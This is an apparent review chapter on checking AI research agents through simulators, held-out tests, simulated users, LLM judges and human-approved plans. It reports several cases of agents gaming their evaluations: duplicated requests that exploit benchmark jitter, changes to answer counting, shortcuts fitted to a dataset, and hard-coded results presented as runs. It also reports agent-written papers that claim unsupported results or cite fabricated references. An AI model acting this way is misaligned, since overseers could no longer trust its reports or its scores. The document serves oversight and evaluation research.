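GPT-6 Astra solved both problems of a pair in 79 of 87 attempts and GPT-6.1 Sol in 65, while no other model did so in more than 37. Newer models tended to do better than older ones in the same family, so the weaker results may soon be out of date. All the models did well with the unaltered simulator ($J$ was 90 for Grok 4.7 and at least 97 for the others), so a good score with a sound simulator is no evidence that a model will notice an unsound one.

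In about a quarter of the answers that correctly described the limitation, the model still chose the wrong design. Gemini 3.8 Flash identified the missing network queue on both workloads in the earlier table. With the larger transfers, it estimated that moving would take about 2.02 seconds, close to the reference value of 2.056, and correctly switched to staying. With the smaller transfers, it mentioned severe contention but made no estimate, and switched away from the right design. GPT-6.1 Sol estimated the effect on the smaller transfers, got 3.03 seconds, and kept the right design.

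Asking a model to check its own answer had mixed results. After each first choice, the researchers asked the model to review it and name any limitation that mattered, without giving it new evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices and introduced 10 new errors, which raised $J$ by 12 points. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15, for a gain of one point. GPT-6 Astra mostly returned to good designs it had dropped at first.

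In a separate run, the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol to read the simulator's code and compare it with the description before giving its first answer. The model identified the limitation in 166 of 174 answers, up from 112 without the instruction. It solved more of the 87 overturned problems (59, up from 34) but fewer of the upheld ones (60, down from 76). Because the instruction implies that something is wrong, it probably biased the model toward finding faults as well as giving it more information.

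A more specific instruction worked better. In two small side experiments, the researchers told models to check whether the limitation affects all designs equally, and not to keep or drop a design merely because a limitation exists. The models solved both problems of a pair in 37 of 60 attempts in each experiment, up from 31 in one and 30 in the other.

There is also some evidence that reading the simulator matters more than reading its scores. GPT-6.1 Sol had a $J$ of 89 with only the code and settings, and 86 when it also had the simulator's outputs. GPT-5.6 Sol had a $J$ of 59 without the outputs and 63 with them. The comparison covers only two models, but it fits the advice to write down criteria before looking at a score.

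The study's main weakness is that its correct answers come from another simulator, and nobody has tested the reversed choices on real hardware. It also covers only one kind of system. The models could compare the code with a correct written description, but the dangerous omissions in a real simulator may be ones nobody wrote down. A strong model can still save a specialist time by drafting the estimate of each limitation's effect, as long as the specialist checks the number and not just the warning.

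### A shortcut that a hidden test would reward

Some simulator limitations favor no existing design and do harm only when an agent writes a design that exploits them. This happened to Burgelin, Guerraoui and colleagues in *The End of Consensus Research?* (October 2026). A consensus protocol lets copies of a database in different places agree on the order of changes, even when some copies fail. Cheng and colleagues had called consensus a poor fit for AI-driven search because its logic is spread over many interacting parts. Burgelin's group gave a coding agent built on GPT-6.1 Sol a library of notes on published protocols, a code framework and tools for writing formal proofs. In about 24 hours, at an estimated cost of $199, the agent produced a new protocol called A-GREEMENT.

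The protocol had a lower average response time than its rivals on emulated networks with five or nine copies of the database. When half the requests were writes, its average was 12.2% below that of the fastest alternative, although its 99th-percentile response time was 13.8% higher. With 5% writes, the average was 33.3% lower.

During its search, the agent also found a way to reduce the measured time without improving the protocol. It sent the same request at the same moment over two connections to the same machine and used whichever copy arrived first. The benchmark added an independent random delay, called jitter, to each message, so the second copy gave the request another chance at a short delay. On a real network, two messages sent together to the same machine meet nearly the same conditions, so sending a second copy saves almost no time.

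For a rough estimate of what the trick gains, assume that jitter is uniformly distributed between $-J$ and $+J$, where $J$ now stands for the size of the jitter. The average jitter is zero for one message and $-J/3$ for the smaller of two independent draws. At the benchmark's largest setting, 20 ms, a second copy therefore gains 6.7 ms per message, and a third would raise the gain to 10 ms. An agent trying to lower the score has an incentive to keep adding copies.

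Burgelin and colleagues had already seen the agent take shortcuts that suited the benchmark, so they added a separate test set and told the agent it existed, but hid its details. This discouraged hard-coding but would not have exposed the doubled requests. If the hidden test had new locations, traffic and data but drew the jitter in the same way, doubling would gain the same 6.7 ms on every hidden case, and the test would appear to confirm the improvement. A held-out test can reveal that a design depends on a particular feature only if that feature differs between the two sets.

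A correctness proof wouldn't have helped, because doubling requests doesn't affect correctness. The machines recognize a repeated request by its identifier and carry it out once. A ban on duplicate requests would have been too broad, because the final protocol still sends some reads to two different copies of the database and takes the first valid answer, since one copy may be waiting for a write to finish. This can really shorten the wait, because two machines in different places can be held up at different times. Telling the two techniques apart requires someone who knows how networks behave.

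Before the agent's search began, the researchers checked the notes against 22 source papers and chose the failures that a protocol must survive, the performance goals and the test conditions. They recommend watching a search while it runs, since steering it early takes less effort than restarting it, and giving the agent a fixed budget so that it needs less watching. After the search, they read the code behind the improvements and removed the doubled requests and a flaw that the design had inherited from an older protocol called Bodega. They took the final measurements only after making these fixes.

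They also had to check what the agent had formally proved. The agent wrote a description of the protocol in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and proved that clients always see results consistent with a single order of operations. Lean can confirm that the proof follows from the description, but not that the description matches the protocol or the running code. If the description left out what happens when a client gives up waiting and tries again, the proof could be valid while the real system carried out the same write twice. The researchers found that fault in Bodega's code. Like a simulator, the description is a model of the system and can leave things out, so a person has to compare its states, messages and rules with those of the protocol.

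Removing the doubled requests corrected one assumption in the benchmark. The published speeds still come from a computing cluster with emulated delays, so it is unknown how much of the 12% or 33% would remain between real data centers.

### Testing on unseen tasks

Held-out tests are still worth running if they differ meaningfully from the search. Lange and colleagues had agents design an optimizer, a program that improves a solution by repeatedly trying variations of it. The search scored each optimizer on how well it taught Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, to move. All four combinations of agent and model found optimizers that scored higher on Ant than CMA-ES, a standard method.

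The researchers then ran three of these programs, with 16 new random seeds, on seven other simulated robots that had not been used in the search. The program from Claude Opus 5 matched or beat CMA-ES on five robots and did worse on two. No program was best on all seven. The search had evidently shaped the Claude program to suit Ant as well. The program includes a mechanism that widens its own search again late in a run. This mechanism can't switch on during the 50 rounds of each training run, so it could have improved scores only in the much longer Ant runs, which last 2,000 rounds.

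This is fair evidence that the optimizer works beyond the task used to select it. However, all eight robots run in the same physics simulator, Brax, so a program that exploited an error in the physics could have passed all the tests. This hardly matters for a claim about simulated control tasks, but it would matter for one about real robots. Lange and colleagues also recommend choosing such tests before the search begins. They seem not to have done so here, since they describe adding these runs after the agent wrote in its draft paper that the optimizer might not transfer well. Tests chosen afterward can still be informative, but researchers could pick ones that suit the design.

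### A procedure for checking a simulator

The five steps below apply these lessons to the routing rule. How far to take them depends partly on what other checks exist.

1. List what the simulator leaves out, simplifies or computes differently from the real system. The documentation is a good start. Hwang and colleagues collected such admissions from ten simulators, including Vidur, the one in the Glia study, which replaces the context lengths of individual requests with a total. Then read the code for the parts that the design touches, here the queues, the memory and the restarts. The list belongs in the plan that a person approves before the agent writes code.

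2. For each item, ask which candidate it favors and by how much. A missing memory limit favors rules that crowd requests onto a server. A missing delay that every rule incurs equally favors none. Compare the estimate with the winner's lead, as in the network-sharing example. It also helps to imagine a design written purely to exploit the omission, and then to look for signs of it in the winning code.

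3. Vary the assumptions that could matter and see whether the ranking changes. For the router, this could mean running the simulator with half the memory, or with answers twice as long. In the consensus benchmark, giving the same jitter to messages that leave together would have wiped out the gain from doubling. If the ranking holds over the whole plausible range, the exact value isn't needed. If it flips within the range, measure that quantity on the real system before going further.

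4. Test the winner on conditions that the search never used, and choose them in advance. Different traffic is the obvious choice, but at least one test should also change how the simulator works, for example by using a second simulator that another group wrote.

5. Run the old rule and the best two or three new ones on the real system, with one that the simulator ranked low. Hamadanian and colleagues did most of this in their test on real GPUs, using the same type of GPU, the same language model and the same request rate as in the simulation. The trends resembled the simulated ones, but the numbers were not identical. The simulator was therefore good enough to choose the router, while any claim about how much faster it is should use the figures from the real cluster.

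## Simulated users and AI reviewers as substitutes for specialists

A test on real hardware can show whether the simulator picked a good routing rule, but someone still has to judge the agent's code and claims, which takes specialists a long time. In *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, agents recreate the experiments of published machine-learning papers from scratch, and an expert could need tens of hours to grade a single attempt. The study included 646 runs, so at 20 hours each, one person would need more than six years of full-time work to grade them all.

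Developers therefore often use simulated users to correct the agent during the work, and LLM judges or AI reviewers to grade the result.

### Building a simulated user from a recording

A developer can't test a new agent by resending the messages from an old session, because each message responded to what the old agent did. For example, "Don't commit that yet" makes no sense if the new agent hasn't committed anything.

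Kim and colleagues avoid this by using a list of intents and criteria that their system extracts from each recording. One language model drafts the list, a second looks for criteria that are too narrow, such as a required function name, and a third revises it. In a replay, each intent stays blocked until the conditions that prompted it hold again.

Suppose a specialist in the routing project once wrote "now try it with half the memory" after an agent reported a speedup. The intent is to find out whether the speedup holds when memory is short, and the condition is that the agent has reported a speedup. When a new agent reports one, the simulated user asks for this test unless the agent has already run it.

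Kim and colleagues compared simulated users' replies with real ones from 89 sessions. An LLM judge rated their similarity, averaging 53.2 out of 100 for single replies and 44.9 for three in a row. They also replayed each session with one agent told to repeat the actions the real user had complained about and another told to avoid them. The agent that avoided them scored better in 52 sessions and worse in 23. The simulated user clearly responded to what the agents did, but in 37 of the 89 sessions the evaluation did not favor the agent that behaved better.

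### Right moment, wrong reason

*TellOnce* tested its simulated user against five AI researchers' real sessions with agents. The simulated user had to decide whether to correct the agent at 357 moments when a researcher had done so and 433 comparable moments when the researcher had not.

It issued a correction at 95.3% of the moments when the researcher had, and stayed silent at 94.0% of the others. Of its corrections, 86.4% came when the researcher had also made one. The F1 score, which combines the 95.3% and the 86.4% into one number with a maximum of 1, was 0.906.

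The simulated user did much worse at giving the reason for the correction. Human annotators had identified the preference behind each real correction, and the simulated user's message contained that preference in only 66.8% of cases. It therefore missed the reason for about 119 of the 357 real corrections. It was silent at about 17 of these and objected for a different reason at roughly 100. These counts are approximate because the percentages are averages over the five researchers.

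In research, the reason for an objection usually matters more than its timing. Suppose an agent reports that its routing rule is 30% faster than the old one, and a specialist objects because the old rule was run on its default settings. A simulated user that objects at the same point because the plot has no error bars gets full credit for timing. But the agent would then add error bars without fixing the unfair comparison.

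The timing score is also probably too high for ordinary use, because nearly half of the test cases were corrections. If a researcher corrected the agent in only 50 of 1,000 turns, the simulated user would, at the rates above, make about 48 of those corrections and another 57 at turns where the researcher was satisfied (6% of 950). More than half of its corrections would be unwarranted.

### Objections that the recording doesn't contain

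Kim and colleagues state the assumptions behind their simulated user. It interacts with the agent only through the conversation, so it never opens a file, runs a test or looks something up. It accepts anything the recorded user didn't object to. It ignores features of the new agent's work that the recording gives no evidence about, and it is meant to ask only for what the recorded user asked for.

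These rules are reasonable for a fair replay, since a simulated user that made up new demands would no longer represent the person, but they remove much of what a specialist contributes. Suppose the recorded agent used a simulator that modeled memory correctly, so the specialist had no reason to mention it. A new agent writes its own simulator and leaves out the memory limit. The real specialist might notice by reading the file or by running a case that should fill the memory. The simulated user has no recorded complaint about memory, so it accepts the result. The more a new agent's mistakes differ from the old agent's, the less useful the recording is for catching them.

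In 52.2% of the replays Kim and colleagues examined, the simulated user asked for something the real user never requested. These were typically requests any user might make, such as to paste in the changes or rerun the checks. In 21.3% of the replays, the simulated user left out a request that still applied.

A simulated user can also be too helpful. *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 13,530 sessions in which developers changed code with a commercial assistant. The developer described the problem clearly and had the right idea of its cause for five turns in a row in only 0.72% of all sessions, and in 2.81% of those with at least five turns. When the researchers made the simulated user clear and correct throughout, three of the four agents scored higher. GPT-6 Astra gained the most, from 0.580 to 0.656 on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards fixing a bug in few turns. A specialist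 may be clearer than the average developer, but a simulated user that always knows the cause of a problem will make most agents look better than they are.

### Grading with a rubric

For PaperBench, Starace and colleagues broke the expert's job into small questions. Together with an author of each of the 20 papers, they wrote a rubric in the form of a tree. The top of the tree is the paper's contribution as a whole, the branches are its parts, and the 8,316 end points are pass-or-fail criteria that an expert could check in under 15 minutes each. Some ask whether the code is right, some whether it ran, and some whether the results match the paper. The score of each branch is the weighted average of the scores below it:

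$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i S_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Suppose a branch gives weight 1 to correct code, 1 to a completed run and 2 to a matching result. An agent whose code is correct and runs, but whose result doesn't match, scores (1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 50%. An agent can therefore get a middling score without reproducing any of the findings.

The judge is a language model that grades each criterion separately. Before grading, a fresh machine runs the agent's code, so the agent can't get credit for numbers it saved earlier. When the judge checks whether a result matches, it gets the outputs and logs but not the main source code. A program that just printed the expected number could therefore pass that criterion, and only the separate criteria about the code would be likely to expose it.

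Starace and colleagues tested the judge on attempts at five papers that people had graded by hand. With OpenAI's o3-mini, it reached an F1 of 0.83 for about $66 a paper. With the larger o1, it reached 0.84 for $830. The o3-mini judge's accuracy was also 83%, so on an average rubric of 416 criteria it would disagree with the human grader about 70 times. Many of those errors would cancel out in the total score if they were random, but they would add up if the judge tended to accept code that looked plausible. The researchers describe the judge as less accurate than an expert and had not tested it against submissions designed to fool it.

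The first PaperBench scores are now mainly of historical interest. In early 2025, the best agent in the main test, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, people who had or were pursuing machine-learning PhDs scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, while o1 scored 26.6%.

A newer benchmark, *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), has 93 tasks from a broader range of scientific fields. In October 2026 GPT-6 Astra led with an average score of 59.08%, but it passed the 90% threshold for a full reproduction on only 13 tasks. It scored 72.72% for modeling and 52.76% for validation, its weakest stage, where a researcher shows that a result is valid. The average score across all models ranged by field from 34.05% for radio-frequency filters and related surfaces to 84.32% for computational materials science.

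Developers also use such judges to train agents. Hughes (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, reports a judge that writes its own rubric and whose grades have little noise and agree with human assessments of replications. Hughes used these grades as the reward for training a fairly small model, which then beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on replication tasks it had not seen. An agent trained this way also learns whatever the judge wrongly rewards, so people should check its work after training, even if they checked the judge beforehand.

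### The same papers with and without their code

Unlike a replication, a new paper has no known result to match. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) compared three ways to judge new papers written by agents. Claude Code (running Opus 4.6), Codex (GPT-5.4) and Kimi Code (K2.5) each wrote three papers on each of 13 computer science topics, for a total of 117.

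An AI reviewer from Stanford first scored only the manuscripts. The same three agents then reviewed every paper with access to the code, logs and results, and were told to compare every number in the papers' tables with the results file. Finally, two of the researchers together inspected each paper and its files. The table gives the average scores out of 10 and the share of papers in which the human inspectors found each problem.

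| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI score, manuscript only | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| AI score, with code and logs | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Paper doesn't match its code or results | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Fabricated or incorrect references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Experiments too limited | 26% | 41% | 82% |

An AI reviewer that read only the manuscripts rated Claude Code's papers as highly as human work. It gave human submissions to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, an average score of 5.42. But its scores barely separate good papers from bad ones. The conference's human reviewers scored accepted papers 1.52 points above rejected ones, while the AI reviewer scored them only 0.25 points higher. Its written reviews favored acceptance for 52% of the papers the conference rejected.

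When reviewers also had the code and logs, the scores fell and Claude Code's lead over Codex shrank from 0.52 points to 0.09. The human inspection suggests this happened because Codex ran narrow experiments and mostly reported them accurately, while Claude Code was more ambitious and sometimes claimed results that its files didn't support. A reviewer can't see that difference in the manuscript. In one Kimi Code paper, the program hard-coded the benchmark results and produced its "runs" by adding random variation to them. Reviewers gave that paper 4.40 based on the manuscript alone and 2.67 with access to the files.

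Access to the files doesn't explain the whole drop, because the reviewers and their instructions changed too. Scores varied widely by reviewer. Over the same 117 papers, Codex gave an average of 2.9, Claude Code 4.0 and Kimi Code 5.7. Kimi Code gave Claude Code's papers 6.2, higher than their manuscript-only score, so a researcher who relied on it alone would have concluded that those papers looked better once the reviewer could see the code.

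AI reviewers that have the files can also miss problems in them or give those problems too little weight. One Claude Code paper on compilers claimed to have tested 87 benchmark programs, but human inspectors reported that its files supported only 20. The AI reviewers gave it an average score of 5.33, and only one of the 117 papers scored higher. That was below the acceptance mark of 8, but the instructions called for automatic rejection of papers whose numbers don't match their results.

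Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the papers met the standard of a top venue. But the inspectors were the study's own researchers, they read the AI reviews before judging, and they didn't inspect human papers in the same way for comparison. The mismatch rates are more trustworthy than the verdict on overall quality, because whether a number matches a results file is fairly objective. The agents are also several versions behind the current ones, and newer models may fabricate less.

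For the routing project, this suggests giving an AI reviewer the code and logs and asking it specific questions, such as which run produced each number in the report. A specialist can check the answers quickly, but can't tell from a mark of 5.33 what to check.

### The case for substitutes

The strongest argument for AI reviewers is their low cost. A judge that costs $66 a paper can grade work that no specialist would have time to read and that would often go unchecked otherwise. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) make this argument in *Verifying the Verifiers* for studies of public policy, which agents can now produce by the thousand. In their tests, the best models found about 30% of known errors early in 2025, and one found 99% in July 2026. Over the past year, the lowest price of a checker that finds half of the errors fell roughly 90-fold. The 99% result comes from tests with one error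 each and doesn't account for false alarms, which they measured with an earlier model. Still, a checker this sensitive is worth running before a specialist starts to read.

Substitutes also make comparisons between agents fairer. In UserSWE, every agent that attempts a task meets a user with the same sequence of moods and the same information. A real researcher would get tired, learn from the first agent's mistakes and explain the problem better to the next one. People can also learn from replays of their own work. When Kim and colleagues showed 16 people replays of their own sessions, run with other agents, 14 changed how they ranked the agents, and 12 learned that a smaller, cheaper model was good enough for their session.

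Human judgment is also an imperfect standard, since METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their projects had already merged. *PaperScorer* (2026) describes an AI model that predicts whether a conference will accept a paper. For 678 ICLR 2025 papers, its scores correlated with later citations about as well as human review scores did (about 0.25). The correlation is weak, and citations measure attention more than correctness, so this result gives more reason to avoid relying on a single human score than to trust the AI's.

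Agreement between AI models is no substitute for a human standard either. In UserSWE, a model from a different company reviewed each AI judge's decision before it took effect, and rewrote 40.9% of these decisions. The rate was 62.4% when GPT-5.6 Sol was the reviewer and 25.4% when Claude Opus 5 was. Wu and colleagues limited the harm from such disagreements by relying on test results wherever these could decide the question.

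### Calibrating a substitute against specialists

A researcher can find out how far to trust an LLM judge by having a specialist grade a sample of the same work. Suppose the judge has graded 400 agent-written analyses and accepted 240. The specialist has time to grade 60, so the researcher draws 30 at random from those the judge accepted and 30 from those it rejected, mixes them, and hides the judge's grades. The specialist accepts 21 of the 30 that the judge accepted and 3 of the 30 that it rejected.

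Let $a$ be the share of all the work that the judge accepted. Let $g_A$ be the share of the judge's acceptances that the specialist also accepts, and $g_R$ the share of its rejections that the specialist would have accepted. The estimated share of good work is

$$\hat{p} = a\,g_A + (1-a)\,g_R = 0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.46.$$

The judge's 60% was therefore too high. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 35% to 57%, but it still excludes 60%. The judge and the specialist agree on an estimated 78% of the analyses, but anyone who plans to use the analyses that the judge accepted needs to know that 30% of them are bad.

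A few precautions make the estimate more reliable:

- Use separate samples to improve the judge's instructions and to measure its accuracy. If the researcher rewrites the instructions until the judge agrees with the specialist on 60 analyses, its agreement on those 60 will overstate how well it does on the rest.
- Have a second specialist grade about 20 of the same analyses. If two specialists agree only 80% of the time, a judge that agrees with one of them 78% of the time is doing about as well as a person.
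- Compare reasons as well as verdicts. A judge that rejects an analysis for its formatting, when the specialist rejected it for a biased sample, will probably accept the next biased sample that is neatly formatted.
- Estimate the error separately for each agent under comparison. As with a simulator, an error that favors one candidate can reverse the ranking. The manuscript-only reviewer was too generous to Claude Code's papers in particular, because they were more polished than their files justified.
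- Add a few analyses with known defects, such as a simulator with no memory limit. A random sample may contain no example of a rare but serious mistake.

To test a simulated user, the specialist should first work through several real sessions as usual, opening files and running tests, while a colleague records each objection, its reason and what prompted it. The researcher then runs the simulated user on every turn of those sessions, so that corrections are as rare in the test as in real work, and counts how often it objects at the right moment and for the right reason. The researcher can also use the record to estimate how many of the objections the simulated user could raise at all. If 12 of 40 objections came from files or tests that never appeared in the conversation, a simulated user that reads only the conversation has no basis for raising those 12.

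These measurements apply only to the models tested. A new agent makes different mistakes, and an agent trained or selected on the judge's grades will tend to make mistakes the judge misses, so the specialist needs to grade a fresh sample whenever the agent changes.

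## Agreeing the plan before code is written

In plan refinement, a person questions, corrects and approves an agent's plan before the agent writes code. A specialist who notices an unfair comparison at this stage can correct it in one sentence, but if they notice it only after the agent has finished, a day of runs may be wasted. The specialist can also check the finished code against the approved plan, since agents sometimes depart from it.

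### What the plan should settle

Suppose the agent in the routing project proposes this plan:

> Find out where requests wait, write several new routing rules, and test each one in the simulator on the recorded traffic. Keep the rule with the lowest average completion time, run the unit tests, and report the improvement over the current rule.

An agent could follow this plan exactly and still choose rule B, which packs requests onto servers until their memory is full. The table shows what a specialist might add.

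| | Weak plan | Corrected plan |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Find a better routing rule | Does any new rule cut the average completion time on these four servers when traffic comes in bursts? |
| Data | The recorded traffic | Monday to Wednesday for the search; the agent has no access to Thursday and Friday |
| Baselines | The current rule | The shortest-queue rule, with as many tuning runs as the new rule, and a rule that uses each server in turn |
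| Assumptions | None stated | The simulator reproduces memory shortages; before the search, its restart rate and average delay must match the server logs within 5% |
| Success measure | Lowest average completion time | Average at least 10% lower, 99th percentile no higher, and every request finishes exactly once |
| Held-out checks | The unit tests | Thursday's and Friday's traffic, half the memory, and then the real servers |
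| Stop and ask if | Nothing listed | The simulator doesn't match the logs, the old rule's known delay doesn't come out right, or the agent wants to change the simulator, the score or a tolerance |

With the corrected plan, the agent would find that the logs record restarts but the simulator produces none, and it would have to stop and ask before scoring any rules. The 10% margin should be larger than the error that the simulator's known omissions could cause, because otherwise that error alone could explain the improvement.

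Assumptions are the hardest item to check because they can be easy to miss in a tidy plan. For *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners. One described a plan that depended on a connection the company's network didn't allow, a restriction documented deep in another team's wiki. Their planning tool, also called Waypoint, has the agent label each assumption as something it saw in the code, a claim from a named outside source, something a planned check will test, or an unsupported assertion. A specialist can then go straight to the unsupported ones.

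The plan should require the agent to stop at events that anyone could observe, because an instruction like "ask if unsure" gives little protection against an agent that is confidently wrong. The plan must also explicitly forbid the agent from changing how its work is scored. The agents that Lange and colleagues caught altering the way answers were counted had never been told to leave the evaluation alone.

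The plan should usually leave the design open. Hints about batching led Cheng and colleagues' search to worse designs. The experts who prepared the A-GREEMENT search instead fixed the goals and test conditions and let the agent find the protocol. Leaving the design open is less suitable for code that other people will maintain, because its structure matters as well as its output.

### Separating design from coding

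*Aether.jl* (Ho, 2026) describes this more detailed kind of planning. Aether.jl is an astrophysics code that simulates gas, magnetic fields and dust, for example in the disks where planets form. Ho built it from an empty repository with Claude and GPT agents in 60 logged sessions between July 8 and August 30, 2026.

Each module of the code takes two sessions. In the design session, Ho and the agent discuss how to arrange the data, which functions the module will offer and how it will connect to the rest, but write no source code. The session ends with a design document that records the decisions and the rejected alternatives. One rejected idea was to exchange data between neighboring blocks one direction at a time, which would have needed three consecutive rounds of communication. Without a record of why it was rejected, a later agent might propose it again. If coding would still require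 an architectural decision partway through, Ho splits the task into smaller ones.

A new session then starts with a short map of the project, the style rules for the relevant files, and the design document. The agent proposes an implementation plan, and Ho approves it before the agent writes any code. If an unforeseen problem would require departing from the design document, the agent must stop and ask.

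The new session also keeps the conversation short. Ho found that agents became noticeably less reliable after about 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), particularly when the conversation contained failed attempts from debugging.

A separate session, often using a model from another company, reviews the code for every nontrivial change. The reviewing agent needs only the change, the design document and the rules, so it doesn't see any reasoning that led the first agent to a mistake. However, an error in the design document could mislead both agents, since both treat it as the standard, so Ho's own approval of the design is an important check.

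### Why a person approves every tolerance

The agent writes Aether.jl's test code, but Ho chooses what the tests check, approves every tolerance and inspects the physical solutions. Otherwise, an agent could make a failing test pass by widening its tolerance.

Conservation of mass shows how much damage this could do. The code divides space into cells, and whatever flows out of one cell flows into its neighbor. The total mass in a closed box should therefore stay constant apart from tiny rounding errors. Suppose a test runs for 100 steps and fails if the total changes by more than one part in a trillion. A bug that loses a millionth of the mass at each step loses 0.01% over the test, so the test fails. If the agent raises the tolerance to 0.1%, the test passes with the bug still there. One of Ho's production runs took about 1.5 million steps. Over a run that long, the fraction of the mass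 left would be

$$(1-10^{-6})^{1{,}500{,}000} \approx e^{-1.5} \approx 0.22,$$

so the simulation would lose 78% of its gas.

Ho's rules for tests ban guessed error limits. To test accuracy, the agent solves a problem with a known answer on finer and finer grids. If $E(N)$ is the error with $N$ cells along each side, the measured order of accuracy is

$$p = \log_2 \frac{E(N)}{E(2N)}.$$

A second-order method should have $p$ close to 2, so doubling $N$ should cut the error to a quarter, for example from 0.04 to 0.01. If a bug makes the error fall only to 0.02, the code would still pass a test that accepts any error below 0.05, but it would fail a test that requires $p$ above 1.9, because $p$ is 1.

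Ho first confirms that the measured order agrees with theory and then sets the limit just below it. This takes some judgment. In one published test, a theoretically third-order method came out at 2.7. Ho attributes the difference, which is common in this test, to a part of the method that limits sharp changes near the peaks of a wave. Requiring an order of 3 would have rejected correct code, but accepting any measured value could have set the limit using code with a bug.

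The routing plan's 5% limit on the difference between the simulator and the server logs is a similar weak point. If the agent could raise this limit to 40%, a simulator with no memory limit might pass.

### What the session log records

Ho accepted the agent's work without correction in 20 of the 60 sessions. The other 40 needed human intervention or reversion. In 12 of them, Ho steered or overruled the agent at the design stage. In 27, or 45% of all sessions, Ho corrected or redirected the work during code review. One change was merged and later reverted completely.

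| Main area of intervention | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Software architecture and abstraction | 13 |
| Physics and numerical methods | 12 |
| Naming, documentation and scope of the work | 9 |
| GPU portability and parallel scaling | 6 |

Many of the architectural problems were needless complexity. For example, one agent proposed a dynamic task scheduler where a fixed sequence of steps was enough. A person can reject such a scheduler in a design discussion, before anyone has to read its code.

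More than twice as many sessions in the log needed correction at review as at the design stage, which suggests that careful planning still leaves a lot for code review to catch. Some of those problems would have been hard to foresee, but a better choice of test in the plan might have caught others. In one session, an agent added a published method for calculating flows much slower than sound but left out a pressure term. The omission canceled the benefit of the method, but the code still passed the standard shock tests. Ho found the error by comparing the algebra with the original paper line by line.

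Shock tests involve fast flows, so they are a poor test of a method designed for slow ones. Ho's paper includes a more suitable test, in which a vortex decays at two flow speeds, one a tenth of the other. With the correct method, the energy losses at the two speeds, once scaled for speed, agree to within 1% of the peak rate. With the ordinary method, the peak loss is 32% higher at the slower speed. A plan for any new feature should include at least one test that the old method would fail.

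In 38 sessions, Ho's corrections led to changes in the design documents or the permanent rules. For instance, agents repeatedly put slow input checks inside the main loop until a single rule stopped them. Ho writes that this process improves later sessions, but the published totals don't show whether corrections became less frequent.

One author, Ho, built the code, judged the agents' work and kept the log. Without a comparison group, we can't tell from the log whether the design sessions saved time or prevented errors. Another scientist might have overlooked some of the naming problems or objected to more of the physics. Ho used several models, including Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and the published summary doesn't separate their results. The finished code passes its physics tests and runs about as fast as comparable C++ codes, so the workflow can produce a useful program.

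### Choosing goals and validation data

Other researchers divided the work in a similar way. *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues, 2026), a field report led by OpenAI staff, describes eight projects in which agents repaired, sped up or rewrote research software, mostly for biology. In seven of them, people set the goals and acceptance criteria, chose how to validate the results, and investigated discrepancies, while agents did most of the coding.

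In one project, the researcher Suyash Shringarpure used a model to try to speed up hifiasm, a program of about 178,000 lines that assembles genomes from fragments of DNA. He first gave the model only the source code and a general instruction. Some of its proposals suited only the small development dataset, such as setting fixed sizes for data structures based on that dataset or doing fewer rounds of error correction. Others sped up parts of the program that already took little time.

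Shringarpure revised the instructions to rule out these shortcuts and added measurements of where the program spent its time. The validation plan used three datasets:

- a synthetic genome of 12 million DNA bases for development, to catch crashes, slowdowns and quality problems early;
- a held-out synthetic genome of 200 million bases, to evaluate promising candidates;
- real human data from chromosome 20, to test whether the improvement carried over from synthetic data.

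The acceptance rule required any faster version to match the original program's order of the DNA fragments to within $10^{-12}$ on the chosen measure. The best version, written by GPT-5.5, cut the running time on the held-out synthetic data from 816.9 to 612.0 seconds, or 25.1%. On the human data, the time fell from 734.8 to 626.6 seconds, or 14.7%. The 14.7% is a better guide to what users would gain, because the human data are real and the 25.1% is the best result among several candidates tested on the same held-out set.

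Even a criterion fixed in advance can be too narrow. In a rewrite of bayesm, a package for Bayesian statistics, the basic version met its agreed tolerances, but later extensions contained errors even though their overall results were plausible. According to The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software*, the researchers found one of these errors only when they tested the program on thousands of synthetic datasets with known answers. In this kind of test, the researcher chooses a true value at random, generates data from it, and checks where it ranks among the values the program draws. Over many datasets, every rank should be about equally common. A plan for new statistical code should specify a check like this, because averages can agree even when a distribution is too wide or lopsided.

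A check can also fail when the code is correct. HelixForge, another of the projects, inserts known mutations into real DNA data. One of its quality checks raised a false alarm because of how it sampled the data, and in response the agents changed the main program, which wasn't at fault. Any failed check whose cause the agent can't establish is therefore a useful addition to the stop-and-ask list.

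When code must exactly reproduce a trusted program's output, one sentence can settle most of the plan. For example, HI.SIM, which simulates DNA sequencing, had to produce the same output as before, byte for byte. The agent built its own benchmark and regression checks, and cut the running time by about 31% with essentially no human help after the first prompt.

Li and colleagues collected the accounts from people who had already completed such projects, and didn't reproduce every result. The report shows how people worked with agents, but can't show how often such projects fail or how much the planning contributed.

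### Whether feedback on the plan improves the result

*Agent Laboratory* (2025), an early comparison of autonomous and human-guided research, tests a system that reviews literature, plans and runs experiments, and writes a report. In its co-pilot mode, a researcher reviews the work after every stage and either lets the agents continue or has them repeat the stage with notes. Outside researchers gave the guided papers an average of 4.38 out of 10, against 3.8 for autonomous papers. The average accepted paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, scored 5.85.

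The reported gain in quality, 0.75 on a four-point scale, is harder to interpret. The guided papers were written with OpenAI's o1-mini, but they were compared with autonomous papers from three models. Compared with o1-mini's autonomous papers alone, the gain was 0.45. The researchers had also chosen the topics for half of the guided papers. Since they gave feedback at every stage, the scores can't show how much the planning feedback helped. The models are also well out of date.

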